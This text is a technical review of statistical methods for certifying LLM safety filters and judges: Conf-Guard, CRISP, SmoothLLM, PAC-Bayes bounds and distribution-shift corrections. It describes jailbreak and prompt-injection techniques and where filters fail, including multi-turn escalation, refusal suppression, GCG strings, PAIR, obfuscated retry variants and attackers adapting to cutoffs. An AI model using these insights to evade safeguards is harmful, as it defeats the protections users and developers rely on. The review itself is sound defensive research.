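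False alarms matter more when a tester draws many answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a set of 10,000 harmless answers would give at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Some of the increase that Angell and colleagues found could come from such mistakes. Their judge can't have had a false alarm rate that high on Olmo-3-7B's answers, since it flagged none of the 10,000 answers for most requests, but it may have made more mistakes on other models' answers.

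The correction for judge errors by Feng and colleagues can require a great many human labels. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails less than 5% of the time, using a judge that flags 90% of real failures and 5% of acceptable answers. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time would have a measured rate of

0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.05 = 9.25%.

The measured rate must fall below 9.25% by a margin that allows for sampling error. With A for the permitted failure rate and A′ for the measured rate that corresponds to it, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.645 times the square root of

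A′(1 − A′)/n + A² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − A)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀.

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers that people have labelled. With n = 10,000, n₁ = 50 and n₀ = 450, the margin is 1.7 percentage points. The developer can certify the model if the judge flags less than about 7.5% of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 3%.

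In this example, uncertainty about the false alarm rate accounts for 88% of the variance. If the judge labeled a million answers instead of 10,000, the cutoff would rise only from 7.54% to 7.61%. Extra human labels on acceptable answers would help the developer much more.

The problem gets worse for rare failures. With the same judge and human labels, a developer certifying a failure rate below 0.1% would need the judge to flag less than about 3.4% of answers. But the judge flags 5% of acceptable answers, so even a perfect model would usually fail the test. Raising the cutoff to 5% would require roughly 180,000 human labels on acceptable answers. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a permitted failure rate of 25%, where a few percentage points of judge error matter much less.

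The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the human-labelled answers as on the test answers. A judge checked on plain requests may miss many more failures when the requests are disguised. The developer therefore has to collect human labels on answers from the same distribution as the test, and collect new ones when that distribution changes.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

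Companies test models on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but deployed models receive billions. A test can therefore miss serious failures even if its prompts are perfectly representative. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from prompts that have not yet produced any. They call r(x) the elicitation probability of a prompt x and study how its largest values grow as the number of prompts increases.

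Their method converts each elicitation probability r into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln r),

which rises with r. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts whose score exceeds ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer prompts have higher scores. Let ψₙ be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition, S(ψₙ) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −ln n. Substituting gives −ln n = aψₙ + b, and therefore

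ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The published formula has ln n − b instead of ln n + b. This looks like a mistake, because it doesn't follow from the previous line and conflicts with the derivation in the paper's appendix.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then calculate ψₙ for a larger n and convert it back with r = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). In an example with just two measured points, one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4.

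| One prompt in | Elicitation probability above | −ln r | Score ψ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.82 | −2.63 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 6.14 | −1.81 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.09 | −1.41 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in n adds 0.405 to the score, which is the same as dividing −ln r by 1.5. The forecast for one prompt in 100,000 is therefore about 1.7%, and it did not require any test prompt with a value close to that. The example also confirms the sign of b, because with the same a and b the published formula would give about 99% for one prompt in 100, where the measured value was one in a million.

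The forecast is sensitive to errors in the measured points. If the value for one prompt in 1,000 were 3 × 10^-4 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 6.1%. If it were 3 × 10^-5, the forecast would be 0.27%, less than a twentieth as high. Jones and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting ten points, but they acknowledge that the result still depends on which prompts are in the test.

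The case for a straight line comes partly from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel, gives a straight line for ln S in the tail. Jones and colleagues argue that the Gumbel should apply here by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. Picking the most effective of n prompts is also a form of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. This argument is a reason to try a straight line, but the evidence that it fits has to come from the forecasts.

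Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

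The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, so a rate of 34% is fairly reassuring. It also suggests that the method tends to guess too high, because even a forecast set at the exact level that one prompt in n exceeds would underestimate the highest of n prompts about 63% of the time. The chance that none of the n prompts exceeds that level is about 37%.

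In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. The model could give the same information in other words, so this probability understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling would reduce the computation needed to measure full answers this way.

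Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst risk among new prompts, with good results. They randomly chose 30% of 7,725 paraphrases for measurement and used the other 70% to check the predictions. If they split the paraphrases individually, as their description suggests, almost every original request had versions in both groups. In that case, the test shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of known requests, which is easier than predicting it for new requests.

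The aggregate risk can be large even when every elicitation probability is small. If 100,000 users each send a prompt with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this aggregate risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 prompts.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and the misuse experiments also assume that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues accept these assumptions to isolate the effect of scale, which can cause a test to miss failures even when the distribution stays the same. They also hope that, for many risks, past prompts are representative of future ones, so that a developer could build a test from earlier use or a small trial release. They concede that a trial release doesn't capture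 changes over time and that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model, which could change the tail that the line describes.

Jones and colleagues considered searching directly for prompts that cause harm as an alternative to forecasting. A search can miss some failures and find others so rare that they would never occur in use. The researchers therefore see forecasting and searching as methods that rest on different assumptions, and suggest that developers weigh one against the other. They also propose continuing to forecast after release, when a developer could refit the line to recent traffic and check whether the highest elicitation probabilities are rising faster than predicted.

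## Calibrating a filter on collected attacks

Testing on sampled prompts measures an existing filter's failure rate. A developer who has collected some attacks can also choose a target failure rate and set the filter's threshold to meet it. Conformal calibration does this, with a proof that holds for any scoring method and any distribution of attacks, as long as future attacks come from the same distribution as the collected ones. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies it to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of a conversation.

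### Setting the threshold by rank

Conf-Guard scores each reply before the user sees it. A low score means the conversation looks like a jailbreak. If the score is at or below a threshold λ, the system withholds the reply and ends the conversation, so a higher λ makes the filter stricter. To set λ, the developer needs a calibration set of malicious conversations, each labeled at the first reply that the user should not have seen.

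One conversation from the paper's tests begins with a question about famous sports rivalries. In the second turn the user asks about "unorthodox" ways to unsettle an opposing team, and by the sixth the model is explaining how to frame an athlete with a deepfake video. The first reply labeled bad is at turn 2, where the model mentions fans who let off fireworks outside a visiting team's hotel. Conf-Guard withheld that reply, so it stopped the conversation in time. Other filters, at their default thresholds, flagged the conversation only at turns 4 to 6 or missed it. The guarantee relies on the label, even though many people would call the fireworks reply harmless.

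Each malicious conversation has a critical value, which is the lowest score at any turn up to and including the first bad reply. The filter stops the conversation in time if λ is at least this value. Let n be the number of calibration conversations and γ the share of attacks that the developer wants to stop. Conf-Guard picks the lowest λ at which the filter stops at least (n + 1)γ of the n conversations in time. With 60 conversations and γ = 0.9, (n + 1)γ is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so the filter must stop at least 55 of them, and λ is the 55th lowest critical value.

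The proof uses only the ranks of the critical values, of which there are 61 once a new attack is added to the 60 collected ones. It assumes that the 61 conversations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. If there are no ties, the new attack is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 61. The filter stops it in time if it ranks among the lowest 55, which has a probability of 55/61, or 90.2%. If the filter stopped only 54 of the 60 collected attacks, the probability would be 54/61, or 88.5%.

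This argument holds even for a useless score, because the filter then meets the target by halting nearly every conversation, harmless or not. The same happens when the calibration set is too small. With eight conversations and γ = 0.9, the filter would have to stop 8.1 of them, which is impossible, so Conf-Guard ends every conversation before the first reply. Zhang and colleagues rightly say that the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but at this target a filter needs at least nine attacks to be useful.

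### The guarantee for one particular filter

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new attacks. A developer calibrates once and deploys one filter, which may stop a higher or lower share of attacks. If scores have no ties, calibrating on 60 independent attacks with a threshold at the 55th critical value gives that share exactly a Beta(55, 6) distribution, with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. The filter stops fewer than 90% of attacks in about 44% of calibrations, and fewer than 85% in about 10%.

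A developer who wants 95% confidence that this particular filter stops at least 90% of attacks must choose a stricter threshold that stops 59 of the 60. More data also helps. With 416 conversations, the size of the larger calibration sets in the paper, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues drew small calibration sets from their data 200 times for each size and target, and found that the spread of results narrowed as the sets grew.

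### Results on generated and human-written attacks

Zhang and colleagues build their scores from the jailbreak probability given by an existing guardrail classifier and the average distance from a prompt or reply to its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless ones. The outlier detectors for single prompts used a similar distance but controlled false refusals, whereas calibrating on attacks controls missed attacks.

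To get enough labelled conversations, Zhang and colleagues had one language model attack another. The attacker used 13 strategies across ten topics. One strategy, refusal suppression, tells the model not to use phrases such as "I cannot". They built six datasets from three sources:

- Gemini models attacking Gemini models;
- GPT models attacking GPT models;
- attack prompts by human testers, with replies from a Gemini model, alongside harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use.

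Each source supplied two datasets, one with the responding model's normal safety behaviour and one with instructions that made it comply more readily. Zhang and colleagues tested six classifiers on replies and seven on prompts alone, each on all six datasets, for a total of 78 combinations. They report no violations of the guarantee beyond small shortfalls that chance could explain.

The detailed results include one large excess over the expected limit. With the classifier Qwen3Guard, the human-written attacks and the compliant model, one setting should have let through at most 45% of attacks on average, but 57% succeeded. With 178 calibration attacks and 89 test attacks, an excess this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so one or two among 78 combinations are not surprising.

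For each dataset, the next table shows the version of Conf-Guard that did best on separate validation data, with the threshold set so that it halts 5% of harmless conversations. An attack succeeds if the user sees at least one bad reply. The permitted rate is 1 − γ.

| Attacks | Responding model | Permitted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Compliant | 55.5% | 47.2% | 56.2% |
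| Human-written | Normal | 42.5% | 19.8% | 31.4% |
| Gemini | Compliant | 14.5% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemini | Normal | 26.5% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT | Compliant | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT | Normal | 5.0% | 3.8% | 5.8% |

So the guarantee can hold and still be weak. On human-written attacks against the compliant model, a developer who can tolerate 5% false refusals is guaranteed to stop only 44.5% of attacks. Even at 15% false refusals, the best version missed 19% of attacks, so stopping 90% would require a false refusal rate above 15%. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to set γ in advance, based on how much risk they can accept, instead of choosing it from results like these.

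Human testers may write better attacks, but the harmless conversations also differ between the sources. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a filter, it halted none of the model-generated harmless conversations but about 13% of those from WildChat. It also caught more of the human-written attacks than of the generated ones. The poor results on human-written attacks therefore seem to come at least partly from the harmless conversations, because real ones are harder to tell apart from attacks.

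In the rows for the normal model, the filter gets credit for the model's own refusals. Several filters stopped none of the human-written attacks early, yet only 51% of those attacks succeeded, so about half failed against the normal model on its own. Of the attacks that would have worked, about 39% got past Conf-Guard.

Choosing the best version also required a second set of malicious conversations about as large as the calibration set. Zhang and colleagues present the method as suitable for developers with few attacks. 60 attacks may well be enough to set a threshold, but a developer who also wants to compare scores will need more.

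The attacker model also labelled its own prompts, and the responding model labelled its own replies. Three people checked a tenth of the malicious conversations in three of the datasets and agreed with the labels on 95.5% of turns. That is good agreement, but the 4.5% disagreement rate on single turns is higher than the 3% of attacks that a 97% target allows through.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026) rely even more heavily on a model's judgement in *C-SafeGen*. They generate an answer claim by claim, go back whenever a guardrail model flags a claim, and use similar statistics to bound the risk of the result. But they define risk as the guardrail model's probability that the answer is unsafe, so an unsafe answer counts as safe if the guardrail fails to detect it. Their tests included requests with appended attack strings, but they had optimised those strings against the language model, not the guardrail.

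### Attackers outside the pool

Zhang and colleagues say that people can easily mistake exchangeability for a much stronger assumption than it is. Only whole conversations must be exchangeable, not the turns within them, so an attacker may change tactics as a conversation goes on. Conversations are exchangeable if someone draws an attacker at random from a fixed pool for each one and asks that attacker to do their best. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer could do this by hiring randomly selected red teams.

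This is correct about the calibration set, but the theorem also requires the next attack to come from the same pool. Although hiring teams at random makes their conversations exchangeable with one another, it doesn't ensure that a stranger who attacks the deployed system is a random draw from the teams the developer could have hired.

Hiring also tends to produce clusters, like the families of similar prompts in test sets. Suppose six teams supply ten conversations each, and each team's attacks are so alike that they share one critical value. The developer then has only six observations instead of 60. Even if the threshold stops all six teams, it guarantees only a 6/7 (86%) chance of stopping a seventh. Attacks from a real team vary more than this, but ranking 60 conversations gives a 90% guarantee only if the developer draws a new attacker for each one.

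To test attack strategies missing from the calibration set, Zhang and colleagues calibrated on ten of the 13 strategies and tested only on the other three (ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door), using the compliant Gemini dataset and every classifier. With this split, the guarantee failed in some cases, for example with the classifier LlamaPromptGuard-2. They plot the results but do not state how large the violations were. They conclude that Conf-Guard "can be quite robust to distribution shifts". That is fair for this test, but the shift was mild because the same model wrote the attacks in both groups, on the same topics and against the same responding model. Methods exist for adjusting a threshold to a known shift or bounding the loss from it, but they leave these to future work.

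The attackers in the calibration set never faced the filter. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark in which an automated attacker attacks guardrails, but according to their instructions to the attacker, it exchanged messages only with the responding model. They then applied every filter to the same finished conversations. The human testers were even further removed from the filter, because their prompts came from an existing collection and a Gemini model wrote new replies. When a filter is deployed, an attacker whose conversation it cuts off learns that the last message went too far and can start again more carefully.

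A developer could collect new attacks against the filter at a provisional threshold and then recalibrate. This would be an improvement, but those attackers might have behaved differently against the new threshold. Anyone who can add conversations to the calibration set could also deliberately distort the threshold.

Even with a fixed pool, the guarantee is an average over the pool. If the 13 strategies are equally common, each accounts for 7.7% of attacks, so a filter could stop 90% of attacks overall and still miss every attack that uses one particular strategy. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, and repeated attempts raise an attacker's chances.

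### Certifying a judge's instructions

Conf-Guard needs a score to compare with a threshold. Many commercial language models return only text, so a developer who uses one as a judge gets a verdict of "block" or "allow" and has no threshold to adjust. Jawad and colleagues adjust the judge's system prompt instead. They look for the prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs while keeping the certified missed-attack rate at most α. Their guarantee applies to the prompt the developer deploys, with 90% confidence over the choice of calibration data, so it avoids the averaging in Conf-Guard.

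The simpler procedure, CPS, generates 20 candidate prompts from training data and tests them all on separate certification data. Correcting for 20 tests makes it harder for any prompt to qualify. The Deepset dataset has only 149 attacks for certification, so CPS can certify a miss rate of at most 10% only if a prompt misses no more than five of them, or 3.4%. On BIPIA, a larger collection of documents with hidden instructions, the limit is about 67 of 903, or 7.4%. CPS found no qualifying prompt in four of 12 prompt-injection settings, including both 10% settings on Deepset.

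The second procedure, CRISP, uses the certification results to write better prompts. This is risky, because a search that sees the certification data repeatedly can end up fitting its quirks. CRISP therefore restricts what the search learns:

1. It computes an upper bound on the new prompt's missed-attack rate from the training data. If this exceeds α, it rejects the prompt without consulting the certification data.
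2. Otherwise, it computes the same kind of bound from the certification data. If that bound is lower than the one from the training data, the search learns only that the prompt passed this check.
3. If the check fails, the search receives a coarsely rounded estimate, and CRISP charges the failure to a limited budget. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings. Wherever either procedure certified a prompt, the missed-attack rate on new test data stayed within the target. Jawad and colleagues also split BIPIA again 50 times and ran CRISP on each split. With a target of 20%, it certified a prompt 49 times, and the missed-attack rate on the test data was within the target every time, averaging 9%. The guarantee was for success at least 90% of the time, so the method is conservative. All the test attacks came from the same collections as the certification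 attacks.

The strictest targets lead the filter to block many harmless documents. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the CRISP prompt for a 10% target on BIPIA missed only 2% of attacks but blocked 42% of harmless documents. Relaxing the target to 20% raised the share of missed attacks to 11% and cut the share of harmless documents blocked to 14%.

Jawad and colleagues then tested repeated attempts, using 30 attacks from BIPIA. They made a list of variants of each attack, with changes such as random capitals, misspellings or harmless padding around the malicious instruction. An attack succeeded within N attempts if the judge allowed any of its first N variants. The success rate reached 80% by 40 attempts with an uncertified prompt from the optimiser MIPROv2, and by 100 attempts with a prompt from GEPA, another optimiser. With the strictest CRISP prompt, it stayed at or below 7% through 100 attempts.

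If each variant had an independent 2% chance of getting through, 87% of attacks would have succeeded within 100 attempts. The judge evidently blocked nearly every variant of most attacks, a much better result than the certificate implies. However, the 7% success rate represents only two of 30 attacks, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. The attacker also used the same fixed list of variants against every judge, so it did not learn from earlier refusals.

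It is also unclear how much of the resistance comes from certification. The two rival prompts let through about 90% of harmless documents, compared with 58% for the CRISP prompt, and a judge that blocks more of everything will resist repeated attempts better. A fair comparison would use prompts with equal false refusal rates. Jawad and colleagues state that their certificate does not cover repeated attempts or attackers who adapt.

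### A certificate fitted to one attack

Some certificates depend on a measured property of known attacks. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. It works well against GCG, an attack that appends a string of optimised gibberish, because small changes often stop the string from working. The original certificate assumed that changing k or more characters always makes the attack fail.

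Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption is false. Attack success fell steadily as they changed more characters, but it levelled off above zero. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes, and estimated ε from known attacks. For GCG against the model Llama 2 (7B), with randomly chosen characters replaced, they fitted

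success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The curve falls below 5% at k = 5.49, so Kumarappan and Mehrotra set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. The probability that at least six of these fall in the attack string is 97.8%, so each copy defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 93%. They say that ten copies are typically enough for a certified success rate of 95%. Their formula gives more than 99.99% for ten copies, and three would be enough to reach 95%.

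The formula is this optimistic because it treats 93% as the success rate against every attack string, while the fitted curve describes an average over many strings. Suppose one string in 20 survives every change and the others always fail. The attacks' average success rate is still 5%, but voting can't help against the string that survives, so about 5% of attacks succeed however many copies the defence makes.

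The curve also changes with the attack, the model and the way the defence alters the text. For GCG on Llama 2, changing ten characters leaves the attack with a fitted success rate of 2% if the characters are scattered and 9.7% if they form one block. PAIR, an attack that rephrases a request persuasively, survives character changes better than GCG because it depends on meaning. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tell developers to refit the curve for each threat, and they assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes. A developer who fits the curve to GCG has no certificate against PAIR. Conformal calibration needs no assumption about a curve's shape, but it depends just as much on which attacks the developer collected.

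### Training and certifying on the same examples

All the methods above need labelled attacks that were not used in training. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) avoid this requirement by using PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a trained model's error on new data using its error on the training data plus a penalty for complexity. They make a very small update to an existing guardrail model and measure complexity by the number of bits needed to write the update down. A simple update can memorise little of the training data, so its training error better predicts its error on new examples.

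For one guardrail model with eight billion parameters, the smallest update takes 80 bits. If the updated model made no mistakes on 792 training examples, the theorem would bound its error on new examples at about 8.4%, with 95% confidence. A separate test on 792 new examples without a mistake would give a bound of 0.4%, so reusing the training data makes the bound much looser. Standard updates on BeaverTails, the largest dataset in the experiments, take 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and their bounds are useless even with 300,567 examples.

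With the small updates, the bounds on BeaverTails range from 16.9% to 22.6% across five guardrail models. The complexity penalty is tiny at that sample size, so nearly all of each bound reflects real error. The bounds count false alarms as well as missed attacks. If only 10% of the examples were harmful, a guardrail that called everything safe would have an error rate of 10% and would meet a 17% bound. A developer who cares about missed attacks would need a separate bound for the harmful examples.

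Lamb and colleagues state that their certificate holds for one distribution of prompts and responses, which depends on the model that writes the responses, its settings, its system prompt and the people who use it. That distribution may include jailbreaks, which make up one of their four datasets. If the distribution changes, the developer has to compute the certificate again. For a fixed judge this takes only one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution, but the developer can't collect that sample until the new attacks have begun.

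## How error in the assumed distribution changes the real risk

Even before a developer has labelled examples of new attacks, they can calculate a ceiling on the failure rate under the threat distribution p if p differs from the assumed distribution q by at most a stated amount. The ceiling depends on how they measure the difference.

### Three measures of the difference

Let A be the set of attacks that a filter misses, and suppose the certified rate q(A) is 1%. The real rate is p(A).

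**Total variation** is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any one set of prompts:

TV(p, q) = max over sets S of |p(S) − q(S)|.

Since A is one of those sets, p(A) ≤ q(A) + TV(p, q). A total variation distance of 0.05 therefore allows a real rate of up to 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, or 6%. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition, in which the distance is the smallest possible share of mismatched pairs when draws from q are paired with draws from p. To use the bound, a developer has to know that at most 5% of real attacks depart from q, but not what those attacks are.

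**The density ratio** is p(x)/q(x). If it is at most 10 for every prompt x, then

p(A) = sum over x in A of [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x) ≤ 10 × q(A) = 10%.

Here the developer has to know that no kind of attack, including kinds nobody has thought of, is more than ten times as common in use as under the assumed distribution q. If a single kind occurs in use but has zero probability under q, the ratio between its real and assumed frequencies is infinite.

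**The Kullback–Leibler divergence** of p relative to q is the average of ln[p(x)/q(x)] over attacks drawn from p. A few attacks may have a very high ratio as long as the average stays low. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, show how to turn a limit on this kind of divergence into a limit on failures. Sorting the prompts into two groups, missed and caught, can't increase the divergence between p and q. With r = p(A) and a limit of 0.1 nats, this gives

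r × ln(r/0.01) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − r)/0.99] ≤ 0.1.

The left side is 0.099 at r = 8% and 0.121 at r = 9%, so the real rate is at most about 8%. To use this bound, the developer needs the average log ratio over real attacks, which is also infinite if q gives some real attacks zero probability.

The three ceilings look similar only because of the numbers chosen. They lead to clearly different answers when the developer calculates what rate to certify under q in order to guarantee 1% under p.

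| Assumed limit | Real rate if 1% is certified | Rate to certify for a real rate of 1% | Test attacks needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.05 | 6% | Impossible | – |
| Density ratio 10 | 10% | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Divergence 0.1 nats | About 8% | 0.000017% | About 18 million |

The total variation limit allows 5% of attacks to be of a kind that always gets through, and no improvement under q would stop them.

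In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) try to shrink the distance by learning a better q. They start from known harmful responses and use a diffusion language model, which models prompts and responses jointly, to generate prompts likely to lead to them. They then train a chatbot to refuse those prompts. They prove that if the generated prompts are within an average total variation distance ε of the real ones, and the absolute value of the loss never exceeds M, the expected loss differs by at most 2Mε. For a loss that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the bound is 10 percentage points at ε = 0.05, twice the 5 points above.

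The theorem takes ε as given. It also compares prompts only for a fixed harmful response, so it doesn't cover harmful topics missing from the list of responses. In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues kept the 16 most effective of 1,000 generated prompts per behaviour. This is a sensible way to train, but the selected prompts no longer follow the theorem's distribution.

A developer can weaken the requirement by comparing the filter's scores under p and q instead of the prompts. Two sets of prompts may share hardly any text and still get similar scores, and the filter's misses depend only on the scores. The distance between the two score distributions is never larger than the distance between p and q. However, estimating it requires a sample of real attacks, and a developer with a representative sample could just run the filter on it and count the misses.

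### A missing category

Suppose a developer models the filter's scores for harmful prompts as normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, as in a one-dimensional version of the Gaussian-mixture certificates. The filter flags scores above 0, so its certified coverage of harmful prompts is Φ(2) ≈ 97.7%.

Now suppose that some real attacks are in a language that nobody included in the collection, and that their scores have mean −1 and the same deviation. The filter catches Φ(−1) = 15.9% of them. If they make up a share v of real attacks, the coverage is

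(1 − v) × 97.7% + v × 15.9%.

When 5% of attacks are of the new kind (v = 5%), coverage is 93.6%. The miss rate rises from 2.3% to 6.4%, almost threefold. If attackers use only the new kind, coverage is 15.9%.

At v = 5%, the total variation bound gives a ceiling of 6.6%, close to the true 6.4%, because the distance between the two score distributions is only 0.043. The density-ratio bound gives no ceiling, because the ratio of the new attacks' density to the old attacks' density has no upper limit. The ratio is 90 at a score of −1 and about 36,000 at −3.

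More samples from q would not help either. A million draws would put the coverage between 97.70% and 97.75% whether v is 0, 5% or 100%, because v affects only p. Samples from p would reveal the problem quickly. At v = 5%, a random sample of 59 real attacks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the new kind.

Real attacks are not labelled. If the developer studies only the attacks that the filter flagged, the new kind makes up 0.85% of them instead of 5%, and the developer needs about 350 flagged attacks to have the same chance of seeing one. The attacks that the filter misses most often are the least likely to appear in this sample.

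### Estimating the share of unseen types

The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next draw will be of a type not yet seen. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published it in 1953, and that it grew out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The estimate is the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. If 1,000 attacks include 40 techniques that occur once each, about 4% of further attacks from the same source should use a new technique.

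*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the estimate, due to McAllester and Ortiz. With N independent draws and a permitted error probability γ, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the truth. For 1,000 attacks at 95% confidence, that is 16 percentage points either way. A guaranteed margin of one point would take about 257,000 attacks, though the actual error is usually much smaller than the guarantee.

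The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. It is close to 100% if each distinct string is its own type, because almost every prompt is unique, and probably zero if the types are a dozen broad categories. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 1,533 five-second recordings first by activity, which gave 14 types, and then also by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which gave 78. The share of the data in poorly covered types rose at each step. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data lay in types with fewer than five examples.

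Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing estimate, but they say they computed the results from observed frequencies. An unseen type has an observed frequency of zero, so that calculation measures only how thinly the data cover the types seen. Accounting for unseen types requires the number of types that appear once.

If a filter is tested on independent draws from q, even a perfect estimate of the share of unseen attack types in q would not change the certified rate. The 1% already counts failures on rare types in proportion to their probability under q. The estimate is useful as a warning because the developer has no examples of these attacks, and nobody knows how the filter would do if they became common. It doesn't cover types that q never produces, such as the missing language in the example above, which has zero probability under the collection process.

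### Reweighting by a density ratio

Suppose the filter misses 0.5% of hateful prompts and 5.5% of requests for malware. If the collected attacks are 90% hateful and 10% malware, the miss rate is 1%. If the real shares are 70% and 30%, it is 2%. A developer who knows the real shares can calculate this without testing any new attacks, by giving each malware request a weight of 3 and each hateful prompt a weight of 0.78. In general the weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and

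average of misses under p = average under q of w(x) × (1 if the filter misses x, 0 otherwise).

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends this weighting to conformal calibration, the ranking method that Zhang and colleagues use in Conf-Guard. When the developer sets the threshold, each calibration example counts in proportion to its weight. The guarantee holds exactly if the weights are right, if every input possible under p is also possible under q, and if the outcome for a given input follows the same distribution under both. The last condition is easy to meet for a fixed filter and a fixed harm rule, because the prompt's text determines whether the filter misses it.

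Tibshirani and colleagues ran an experiment on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. They set 90% prediction intervals using some of the data, then resampled the test data to favour certain measurements. Ordinary conformal intervals covered only 82.2% of the shifted data. Intervals weighted to correct for the shift covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell the original inputs from the shifted ones and used its odds, which requires new inputs but no labels for them.

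This was a favourable case because there were only five input variables and the simulated shift had exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumes. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which would have made that input's weight infinite, so the researchers capped the probabilities at 0.99. Earlier work generally assumes that the true ratio belongs to a known family of functions, as *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) notes, but nobody has such a family for jailbreaks.

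A filter's developer also has trouble estimating p, the distribution of attacks, from ordinary traffic. The traffic provides plenty of inputs, but they are unlabelled, so the developer doesn't know which are attacks. If the developer used the filter to find them, the sample would exclude the attacks that the filter misses.

Uneven weights also use up data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

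(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the missing-language example, reweighting the collected attacks by score would be nearly useless even with the exact weights. At v = 5%, 300 collected attacks would, in the long run, be about as informative as 14 attacks drawn from the real distribution. At v = 100%, it would take about 8,100 collected attacks to match one real draw. Half of the new attacks score below −1, but a sample of 300 from q usually contains no score that low, so it has no attacks in that range to give extra weight to.

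Later work quantifies these errors but does not remove them. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) includes a certificate with separate terms for errors in the weights and for changes that no weighting of inputs can correct. According to the paper, the absence of an alarm is not evidence of safety, and labelled audits are still necessary. Reweighting requires trust in w instead of q, and w depends on p, so it is an improvement mainly when known kinds of attack change in frequency and the developer can measure the new frequencies.

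### Favouring recent attacks

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach, with weights that the developer fixes in advance. For independent examples, the loss of coverage is at most

2 × [sum of wᵢ × TV(example i, new example)] / (1 + sum of wᵢ),

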